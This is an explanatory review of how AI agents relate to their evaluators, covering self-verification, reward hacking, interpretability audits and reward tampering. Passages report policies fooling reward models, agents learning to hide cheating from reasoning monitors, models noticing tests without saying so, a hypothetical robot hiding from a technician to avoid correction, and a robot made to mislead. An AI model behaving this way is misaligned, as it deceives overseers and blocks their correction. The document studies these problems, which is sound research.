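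A real training run seems unlikely to respond to every direction. This one used about 12,000 solver calls on a model with 7 billion parameters, and examples from that many calls can cover tens of thousands of directions at most. If all the others counted as ignored, sharing would barely lower the bound.

The theorem also doesn't cover the main hazard of sharing weights, which is that a step can make the judge more lenient. It applies only to steps that leave the judge unchanged. In this system, the solver limits leniency because the judge trains on the solver's verdicts and contributes at most 0.3 of the actor's possible 1.3 points.

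The full system solved 70.8% of problems across four kinds of planning task, and 6.4% of the solved translations had changed the problem's meaning. Removing only the judge lowered the first figure to 44.1% and raised the second to 33.3%. Training on the solver's verdict alone gave similar results, 39.8% and 35.7%.

The judge seems to be useful partly because it predicts the solver's verdict imperfectly. Among translations that the solver accepted, it gave faithful ones an average score of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48, whereas a perfect predictor would have scored both groups close to 1. The judge had evidently learned to detect signs of quality that its training target didn't require, and training it to predict the verdict more accurately might remove that ability.

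None of the experiments isolates the effect of sharing on cheating. In the closest one, Zhang and colleagues replaced the shared network with three separate 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on one kind of problem. The success rate fell from 71% to 0%, which shows that the separate models failed to learn the task, as an actor trained alone also did. Zhang and colleagues regard the result as consistent with the theorem, but a model that had learned to fool the solver would have had a high success rate and unfaithful translations.

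### Always answering yes

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the leniency that the theorem leaves out. Their method turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, a request for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel" becomes three questions, about the number of bullets, the subject and the banned word. A verifier answers each question, and a response that satisfies only part of the checklist earns partial credit. They measured progress with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a simple program can check, so a lenient verifier can't raise the score.

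Dash and colleagues first let Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, verify its own answers without safeguards. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this failure always-yes collapse. When a verifier approves everything, all the answers to a prompt get the same score, so GRPO, the training algorithm, has no differences to learn from.

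Besides the shared update, they blame shared bias. A model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it finds easiest to write, and those are the answers it has to judge. Their repaired version adds four safeguards:

1. **Repeated votes.** The model answers each checklist question several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
2. **Gold labels.** It also trains as a verifier on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts.
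3. **Replay.** It trains on its own recent answers, with its own votes as labels. With eight votes, six or more yes votes make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one. The method discards the uncertain cases in between.
4. **A penalty on yes votes.** If an answer fails any item on its checklist, training discourages the yes votes that the answer received.

The combined objective is

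$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_v\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{verifier}} - \lambda_p\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{yes votes}}$$

Only the gold labels bring in information from outside the model, so replay alone could reinforce a mistake the model makes confidently. The penalty applies only to answers that failed at least one item, so a verifier that already approved everything would never trigger it. The penalty can therefore help prevent a collapse but can't reverse one.

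| What verified the answers in training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with gold labels, penalty and 3 votes | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same, with replay | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with replay and 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
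| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2% |
| A separate model with 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that checks the rules exactly | 500 | 88.9% |

The frozen copy comes closest to a direct test of sharing weights. It began with the same abilities as the self-verifying model, but training couldn't change it. The model it judged stayed at its starting score, while the model that judged itself without safeguards lost almost 19 points. The runs had different lengths, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but separate weights seem to have prevented the collapse.

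The safeguards did not produce any improvement, however, and they are sensitive to their settings. Making the penalty five times as strong lowered the score in the first safeguarded run from 75.6% to 74.8%, perhaps because it also suppressed deserved yes votes. The larger gains came from verifiers with more knowledge than the model they judged. With the 20-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the score had already reached 82.4% by step 200, well above the best self-verified result.

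### Updating a separate evaluator

A separate evaluator can stay current if developers keep training it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reward model with one trained alongside the policy. The policy and reward model each had about 1.5 billion parameters. The task was mathematics, and the reward model received the correct final answer along with the policy's solution.

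The frozen reward model failed around step 120. The policy's accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from about 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.1% before training to 30.8% at the end. The policy had found wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, even though the reward model was given the right answer for comparison.

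In the other version, the reward model gets its own update at each training step. For each problem, a rule-based checker selects one policy solution that it accepts as correct. An assistant model rewrites this solution to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher, using the same loss that trains reward models on human comparisons. Both examples resemble the policy's current writing, so the reward model's training data changes as the policy does.

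The checker suits this job because its approvals are reliable. On a benchmark of mathematical answers, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct. Used alone, it would reject many correct answers. It rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers in the benchmark, often because their format was unusual.

With these updates, the policy's training reward stayed around 0.5 and its average accuracy on five tests rose from 54.9% to 58.0%. The reward model remained about 89.7% accurate on a separate benchmark throughout. But a policy trained on the checker's verdicts alone reached 57.5%, so the reward model added only half a point. The experiment also can't show whether the updates helped because the reward model kept changing or because the checker kept correcting it.

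A fixed evaluator doesn't always fail this quickly. Dash and colleagues used a fixed 20-billion-parameter verifier, and the model it trained was still improving between steps 200 and 500. That verifier was almost three times the size of the model it judged and could reason before answering. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model was about as large as its policy and produced only a score.

Other developers limit how long an agent can reward itself. In *Self-Guide*, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, an agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment is worth 0.1 points, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The total reward for an attempt is

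$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the value of the assessment at step $t$, and $R_{\text{task}}$ is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same update trains the assessments and the actions, so the agent could learn to give itself positive assessments to earn more reward. If $\lambda$ is 1, a failed attempt with 30 positive assessments earns 3 points, while a success with 10 positive assessments earns 2.

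The method keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first 40 training steps, raises it to 1 by step 50, and lowers it back to 0 between steps 70 and 80, so training ends with the task reward alone. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 96.9% of simulated household tasks, compared with 86.7% when trained only on the task reward. Almost half of this gain came from having the model write the assessments before acting, without any reward for them. The results show that an agent can benefit from a short period of self-reward, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if the self-reward continued.

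### Why engineers separate policies from critics

In game-playing agents, engineers have a different reason for separating the evaluator, which is that a critic and a policy need different information. In the video game Plunder, which Nafi and colleagues used in their experiments, an on-screen bar shows how much time is left. The critic needs this bar to predict how many more points the agent can win, but the policy needs it much less.

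When the policy and critic share a network, the policy may come to rely on features that help only the critic. These are often details of particular training levels, so the agent plays worse on new levels. For example, the delivery robot's critic might learn to recognize a bakery because trips past it usually ran late. A policy that shared this feature might learn to turn off the road at the bakery, even on a quiet day.

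Nafi and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games, then tested them on new levels. Of their four designs, the one in which the policy and the critic shared the first 10 of 15 convolutional layers did best on their main measure, an average that ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Sharing only the first 5 layers was worse than sharing 10, even though it gave the policy and the critic more separate layers.

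They explain this with two opposing effects. Early layers detect edges and simple shapes, which both the policy and the critic can use, so sharing those layers does little harm. The policy also learns useful features from the critic's training and loses some of them when the networks split early. Fully separate designs make up for this loss with an extra output on the policy network that learns to predict how much better each action is than average. These designs took about 5 to 10 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 3 to 5 for partial separation.

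The exception was Plunder, where only full separation worked. The policy attended mainly to the mark at the end of the bar under full separation, but to the whole bar under partial separation. Nafi and colleagues therefore recommend partial separation unless the critic has a distinct source of information that the policy should ignore.

This kind of interference makes an agent less skilful, but it doesn't let the agent raise its own reward. Training compares the critic's predictions with the rewards the game actually gives. If those predictions became too high, training would lower them.

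### Separate weights or outside evidence

*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested both shared weights and outside judgement in one system. A single 8-billion-parameter model invents diagnostic problems, such as faults in ventilation equipment, and then solves them step by step. A rule engine, built from written knowledge of the field, checks the steps. When the model's solutions conflict, the rule engine chooses between them where its rules allow.

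In the full system, one model invented and solved the problems, and a rule engine judged the solutions. On ventilation faults, this system reasoned correctly from start to finish in 92.7% of cases. Using separate models to invent and solve the problems lowered that rate by 3.6 percentage points. Replacing the rule engine with a learned reward model lowered it by 4.4 points, and replacing it with a vote among the model's own solutions lowered it by 13.9. The 3.6-point drop shows that sharing weights between inventing and solving can help when something else judges the solutions, but it doesn't measure the effect of sharing weights with the evaluator.

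A vote works poorly because solutions from one model can share the same error. Even when all the solutions agreed on a step, the step was wrong 7% to 11% of the time, depending on the field. A simpler version of the system, with no rule engine and rewards only for final answers, reached the right conclusion in 73% of cases across ventilation, medicine and law, but its reasoning was correct in only 32%. During training, the share of steps that broke a rule rose from 4% to 47% in tests on ventilation faults.

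In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Retraining the evaluator may not prevent this, because earlier work found that it reduced over-optimization only with certain choices of data and update method. The survey also describes a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning and caught it cheating. When training used the monitor's verdicts, agents could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

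In these experiments, evidence from outside the training loop mattered more than separate weights. Separation stopped a policy's updates from making its evaluator more lenient, but one policy learned nothing from its frozen evaluator, and another frozen evaluator was badly fooled. Models that shared weights improved when a solver, a rule engine or gold labels kept correcting them. No experiment independently varied outside evidence and weight sharing for an agent and its evaluator, so this conclusion is a judgement based on different tasks and models.

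The outside source also has to check the right thing. The solver in the PDDL experiments was completely independent of the model, yet when a model was trained on the solver's verdicts alone, over a third of its accepted solutions had changed the problem. Checking more can take expert work. The three rule engines for *CoEvo* each took 28 to 62 hours to build, even though they covered fields whose knowledge people had already written down.

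No such program could tell whether the delivery robot's route was considerate. The company would have to keep asking people about recent trips and use their answers to correct the evaluator, much as Leike and colleagues recommend for reward models. Between corrections, separate weights would keep the robot's own training from making the evaluator more lenient.

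## Which design is easier to inspect?

The delivery company can correct its robot's values only if it can find out what they are. It can start by watching the robot, which works equally well with every design, but no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine what an agent values.

### The limits of watching

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how a machine might infer what a person wants from what they do. It defines a planner broadly, as any function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, so the planner includes the person's mistakes and biases as well as their skill. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

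Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces $\pi$ regardless. Ruling out such planners still leaves two opposite explanations:

$$\text{a perfect maximizer of } R \text{ chooses } \arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

$$\text{a perfect minimizer of } -R \text{ chooses } \arg\min_a\,[-R(s,a)]$$

Different combinations of values and planner can produce the same behavior. Suppose the delivery robot takes the towpath on every trip. It may value the park path, the main road and the towpath at 1, 2 and 3 and pick the one it values most. It may value them at −1, −2 and −3 and pick the one it values least. Or it may value all three equally and have a fixed habit of taking the towpath. Observing more trips won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same trips.

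Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The fixed habit is among the simplest explanations, since any program for a pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. This part of the argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

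Observers therefore need an assumption about the planner that they can't get from observation. When an agent has a separate evaluator, its engineers can supply that assumption, because they wrote the planner and know that it picks the option with the highest score. They can't do this for an agent whose values are spread through one network, because nobody wrote its planner. However, the theorem assumes that observers know only the policy, so it doesn't settle what they could learn from the network's internal activity.

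Behaviour can still show whether an agent's choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models and computes a utility, or numerical value, for each outcome. It concludes that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases in their training.

Consistency across many options is unlikely to arise by chance. If an agent tossed a coin for each pair of $n$ options, the probability that its choices would form a ranking without cycles is

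$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

The chance that random choices between pairs of options form a consistent ranking is 75% for three options, 12% for five and about one in ten million for ten. But a consistent ranking may still come from a habit. Brown and Young found that a table of scores predicted most of their maze agents' choices, although nobody had built such a table into the agents. Reading a fitted utility as a value also assumes that the agent picks what it prefers.

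### Questioning a separate evaluator

Inspectors can give a separate evaluator any input and read its score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the underlying language model.

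The smallest reward model scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" above 4, and "ransomware" and "murderers" below −9. But it also scored "pathologist" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues found that the reward models systematically undervalued references to Black people, Jews and homosexuals, possibly as a side effect of training them to prefer harmless answers. A developer who looked only at average accuracy on a benchmark could easily have missed this.

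They also tried reading values directly from fine-tuned language models by looking at their most probable answers, but common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the results. Other prompts might have worked better, but the comparison shows an advantage of using a scorer, whose output is meant to measure only approval, whereas a language model's probabilities also reflect grammar and word frequency. The separation wasn't complete, because the reward models also tended to overvalue frequent tokens.

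Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimization method to look for extreme scores, and found similar biases. This kind of search can find faults but can't rule out worse ones.

The results also depended on how the question was worded. The reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when given the original question, but a negatively worded question reversed this. Reward models with similar training, including some from the same developer, also ranked the tokens very differently, so developers can't assume that one reward model is similar to another they have inspected.

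A single score doesn't reveal what produced it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this for rewards that are already a sum of named components. They train a critic with a separate output $Q_i$ for each component, which estimates how much of that component the agent will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The total is

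$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on component $i$. To measure a component's influence, they ask how far the best action would move if they removed it:

$$I_i(s) = \big\lVert \arg\max_a Q(s,a) - \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) - w_i Q_i(s,a)\,] \big\rVert$$

In practice, they save computation by comparing small steps towards a better action instead of the best actions themselves.

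The delivery robot illustrates why a penalty's influence differs from its size. Its guardrails add a penalty of 10 for the playground and 4 for the busy crossings, and its task penalty is the trip time in minutes.

| Component removed | Park path | Main road | Towpath | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 15 | 14 | Towpath |
| Time | 10 | 4 | 0 | Towpath |
| Playground | 8 | 15 | 14 | Park path |
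| Crossings | 18 | 11 | 14 | Main road |

The towpath's cost comes entirely from time, but removing time from the calculation doesn't change which route is chosen. The choice depends on both the playground penalty and the crossing penalty, even though neither adds anything to the towpath's cost.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. On one run, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two moments, when the penalty for falling had more. At the first, the robot was close to falling into a pit. At the second, it could no longer move forward and stayed standing instead of risking a fall. An engineer could see from this that the robot might need to explore more to get past the second obstacle.

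The extra outputs make the critic harder to train, and a simple version of the method produced worse agents than an ordinary critic. After two changes to the training procedure, the agents did slightly better than those with an ordinary critic, on average, across eight simulated environments, so making a critic readable in this way doesn't have to make an agent less capable. But the method needs a reward with named parts, and a reward model that learned from people's overall preferences has no separate term for the playground that could be removed.

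### When an agent and its evaluator disagree

AlphaZero's value head seems a convenient place to read how the program rates a position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues checked whether these ratings agree with the program's moves. They trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough that they could compare the value head's prediction with the true result in every legal position.

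The program learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but in about 4% of positions its value head confidently predicted a loss when the player could force a win, or the reverse. Sometimes the policy head chose the winning move even though the value head predicted a loss. Anyone who read only the value head would have wrongly concluded that the program had missed the win.

One term in the training objective penalizes the value head for predicting the wrong result, and another penalizes the policy head for departing from the moves that the search favored. No term penalizes the two heads for contradicting each other. The value errors were largest in positions that the program had seldom or never visited, and its search kept these errors from affecting its results against the perfect opponent.

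Grupen and colleagues then looked for similar errors in larger games by forcing the program to play the moves it rated worst. In 100,000 self-play games of Connect Four, they found more than 50,000 different endgame positions with large value errors. They selected these positions because the value head failed there, so the count doesn't measure how often it fails in normal play.

To measure disagreement in these positions, they turned the values of the possible next positions into move probabilities and calculated the KL divergence between those probabilities and the ones from AlphaZero's search, which averaged 0.975. The wrong predictions are real, but this measure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because values between −1 and 1 can't produce near-certain moves under their formula. If one of five moves wins and the others lose, perfectly accurate values give the winning move a probability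 of only 65%. A policy that always chose that move would have a divergence of 0.43, even though the two heads agreed.

Designers can reduce the problem by training for agreement. Grupen and colleagues had AlphaZero sometimes choose its training moves using the value head alone, and gave it extra practice on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions where its value estimates were inconsistent. On the difficult Connect Four positions, the divergence fell to 0.425 and the average squared error of the value estimates fell from 2.36 to 1.29.

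The CoinRun agent had a similar split, with a critic that assigned high value to the wall and a policy that moved right. How much inspectors can learn about an agent from its evaluator depends on how the agent uses the evaluator. If a planner always picks the plan its evaluator scores highest, the scores determine its choice, but inspectors still have to know which plans it will consider and what its world model will predict. AlphaZero's value head only partly explains its moves. A chatbot's reward model shows what developers rewarded, which may differ from what the chatbot learned.

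### Locating goals inside a network

An agent without a scorer may still have parts that correspond to its goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such parts in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

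The researchers first tried to predict the agent's choice from its behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Taking three distances into account, such as how far the cheese was from the place where the routes split, raised this to 82.4%. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk. This fits Turner's description of values as influences that become active in some situations.

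About halfway through the agent's network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues then inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's decisions, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

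Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent. When they set one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in a single channel, to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured control by the typical probability of each correct step towards a target. In small mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it could recover from a wrong move.

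Putting real cheese at the target drew the agent there more effectively than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers didn't find. Some edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the agent less likely to seek cheese, but adding more of that activity had no effect. The researchers had located part of a goal in a network of 3.5 million parameters and could partly control it, but they couldn't list everything the agent pursued.

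### Traits and estimates in language models

For language models, researchers often look for directions in the internal activity. Lambert describes persona vectors, which represent character traits. Starting from a written description of a trait, a program collects the model's activations in examples that show the trait and examples that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

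$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with trait}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding a positive multiple of a trait's vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait without changing the model. Lambert cites one project that made ten vectors, one for each extreme of the five main dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and combined them to control several traits at once.

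Persona vectors let inspectors examine a model that has no separate scorer, but the inspectors have to know which trait to describe. For example, if nobody thinks to look for a preference for option A, no persona vector will reveal it. A vector can also show that a model is being flattering, but may not show what the model would give up to flatter someone.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something more like a critic. They trained a small network to predict, from a language model's activations, whether the model would answer a problem correctly, then removed the inputs the network relied on least. Its predictions held up when it used less than 1% of the activations at a layer. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units value neurons. Before the model starts its answer, these neurons already carry some information about whether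 the answer will be correct, and they carry more by the end.

To find out whether the model uses these neurons, researchers switched off 1% of the units in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on mathematics problems. The table averages the results for four layers.

| Units switched off | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
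| Units that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a standard way to find important units | 65.8% |

Xu and colleagues compared different tasks in only one layer. Switching off the value neurons there cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93% to 53%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points. The neurons were in similar places when they used different datasets, or a second model trained from the same base. They also found another small group of neurons that tracks changes in the estimate. One of these became more active when the model made unexpected progress, and less active when its reasoning went wrong.

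A model may therefore develop something like a critic that nobody designed. But Xu and colleagues use "value" to mean the probability of a correct answer. An equivalent part of the delivery robot would estimate whether the parcel will arrive, which wouldn't show whether the robot cares about children. They also describe their causal evidence as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and switching those off might disrupt reasoning regardless of what they represent.

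### Audits with a known answer

When inspectors study an ordinary model, nobody can tell them whether their conclusions are right. Researchers can solve this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking inspectors to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and with two levels of training to resist discovery. An AI investigator questions each model over several turns, using whichever tools the researchers allow, and then predicts the hidden behaviour. By changing the tools, researchers can measure how much each one helps.

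The models that learned their behaviour from made-up documents were the easiest to audit, and most tools helped, including those that read internal activity. Audit success therefore depends partly on how a model acquired a behaviour. These results are hard to extrapolate to ordinary training, where a value could emerge from many examples that nobody wrote to teach it.

Some newer tools translate a model's activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study to work together:

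1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description in words.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the description leaves out important information, the second copy can't recover it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods. On a benchmark that required fully investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors who used the method did better than those who didn't, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

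The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so it could in principle lead the two copies to use phrases that help with reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they measured. This is encouraging, but an auditor still needs independent evidence before trusting a particular description.

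Other tools are built to detect one kind of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking as it happens, from an internal signal that accompanies it. Developers could use this signal to notice when a model is exploiting its evaluator, but not to learn what else the model values.

### Whether training makes agents harder to read

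A frozen evaluator doesn't change when the agent is trained, so people can question it as easily afterwards as before. The agent's written reasoning may not stay as easy to inspect. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the easiest place to look for their aims. But Wang and colleagues warned in their survey of reward hacking that training against this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions.

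Suppose the delivery robot writes out its reasoning. It takes a forbidden shortcut on 40 of every 100 trips and mentions the shortcut in its reasoning on 30 of those 40. The company then penalizes every mention, and the robot now takes the shortcut on 35 trips per 100 but mentions it on only 5. Someone who read only the reasoning would see shortcuts fall from 30 to 5, when they actually fell from 40 to 35.

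Written reasoning can also become less useful without such a penalty, because more capable models need it less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

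The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a broader decline in monitorability, which its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. For the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing frontier models before release. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

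This makes it more important to read internal activity directly, but interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining it in full. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how they interact. According to Lindsey, it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misconduct they don't mention and investigating its causes. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

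Cammarata is less cautious, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In InceptionV1, an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

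If this is right, a network with spread-out values may be much easier to inspect than most researchers have assumed. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and even an inspector who found the robot's neurons for children, water and parcels would still have to work out how they combine when a school trip comes along the towpath. With a separate scorer, the inspector could describe the school trip to it, read the score it gives the route, and then check whether the planner acts on that score.

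## Which design is harder to tamper with or replace?

If an inspector can query the delivery robot's scorer, then the inspector, an intruder or the robot itself may also be able to change it. An agent can change its evaluator by rewriting the evaluator's code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. Byrnes's film-making AI only fools its cost module, without changing it.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as improper influence on the process that produces an agent's rewards. The agent can change the reward function, or it can corrupt the information that an intact reward function receives, as a robot would by pointing its camera at a wall. The definition excludes merely exploiting a badly designed rule, such as by collecting coins from an endless supply in a video game. But some versions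 of Super Mario have a bug that lets players run new code through a sequence of moves, and an agent that used it to set the score directly would be tampering.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Whether an agent gains by changing its reward function depends on which version of the function it uses to compare plans. Suppose the delivery robot can either deliver its one parcel by the towpath or stay at the depot and rewrite its reward function to return 100 whatever happens.

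| Action | Score from the function in place afterwards | Score from the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite the function | 100 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes whatever its reward function will later return rewrites the function. A robot that judges both futures by its present function delivers the parcel, because the present function gives no points for a parcel left at the depot. It needs no rule against tampering. If $s_t$ is the predicted state at time $t$, $\theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time and $k$ the present moment, the two robots maximize

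$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

The second robot may still resist correction. Suppose its present function wrongly scores the park path 3 and the towpath 1, and a technician plans to fix this tonight. If the robot predicts that it will obey the corrected function tomorrow, it expects meeting the technician to lead to a towpath trip, worth 1 by today's function, and avoiding the technician to lead to a park trip, worth 3. It therefore hides. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the designers deliberately make the agent plan on the false assumption that it will always choose by today's function. Both options are then worth 3, so the robot has no reason to hide.

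Everitt and colleagues work out the best strategy for three kinds of agent in a small grid world. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent change it. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that judges by its present function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that also judges by its present function but ignores the coming change collects diamonds, as intended.

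These results depend on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. For example, if other road users could read the robot's reward function and gave way to cautious robots, the robot could gain by changing the function even if it judged the outcome by the old one. The analysis also assumes that the agent maximizes the stated sum, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else.

Another solution is to have the agent treat people's feedback as evidence about what they want. The agent then has no reason to falsify the feedback. But it may have a reason to extract more feedback, for example by interrogating its user, and it may ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

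### What immutability secures

LeCun's planner scores predicted states with its current cost module, so rewriting the module wouldn't improve a plan's score. His critic is more vulnerable because it learns from recorded costs. If something once lowered the robot's intrinsic cost by altering the module, the critic could learn to predict low costs after such alterations. Making the intrinsic cost immutable prevents this, as well as the drift through training that LeCun wanted to avoid.

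Making the module immutable doesn't protect the parts around it. The robot can still point its camera at a wall, the configurator can change the weight on a guardrail, and the fast policy can act without using the module. An intruder who can't edit the module might disconnect it and install another.

If nobody could change the module, its owners couldn't correct it either. The delivery company, for example, could never add a term for cyclists. Most owners would therefore want some way to change the module, and its security would depend on who could make changes.

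### Inverting an ethical layer

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield showed how little it can take to make a separate evaluator act against the people it serves. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with a right button and a wrong one. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was right. The other had this information, along with an "ethical layer" added to its ordinary controller.

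About once a second, the layer considered five actions, which were to do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score based on its final distance $d$ from the wrong button:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores over 0.99. The layer then combined the two scores into a single value for each action and enforced the action with the highest value, provided the options differed enough. Vanderelst and Winfield compared three versions of the line of code that set this value:

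| Value of an action | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| $q_{\text{person}}$ | Points out the right button when the "person" heads for the wrong one |
| $q_{\text{robot}}$ | Goes to the right button itself, whatever the "person" does |
| $-q_{\text{person}}$ | Points to the wrong button when the "person" heads for the right one |

The modules that generated actions and predicted their results stayed the same, so the robot could use its knowledge of the game equally well for each new aim. The aggressive robot gained nothing from misleading its partner. The partner was programmed to follow any pointing, so the experiment is evidence about how easily someone can switch a robot's aim, not about how easily a robot can deceive people.

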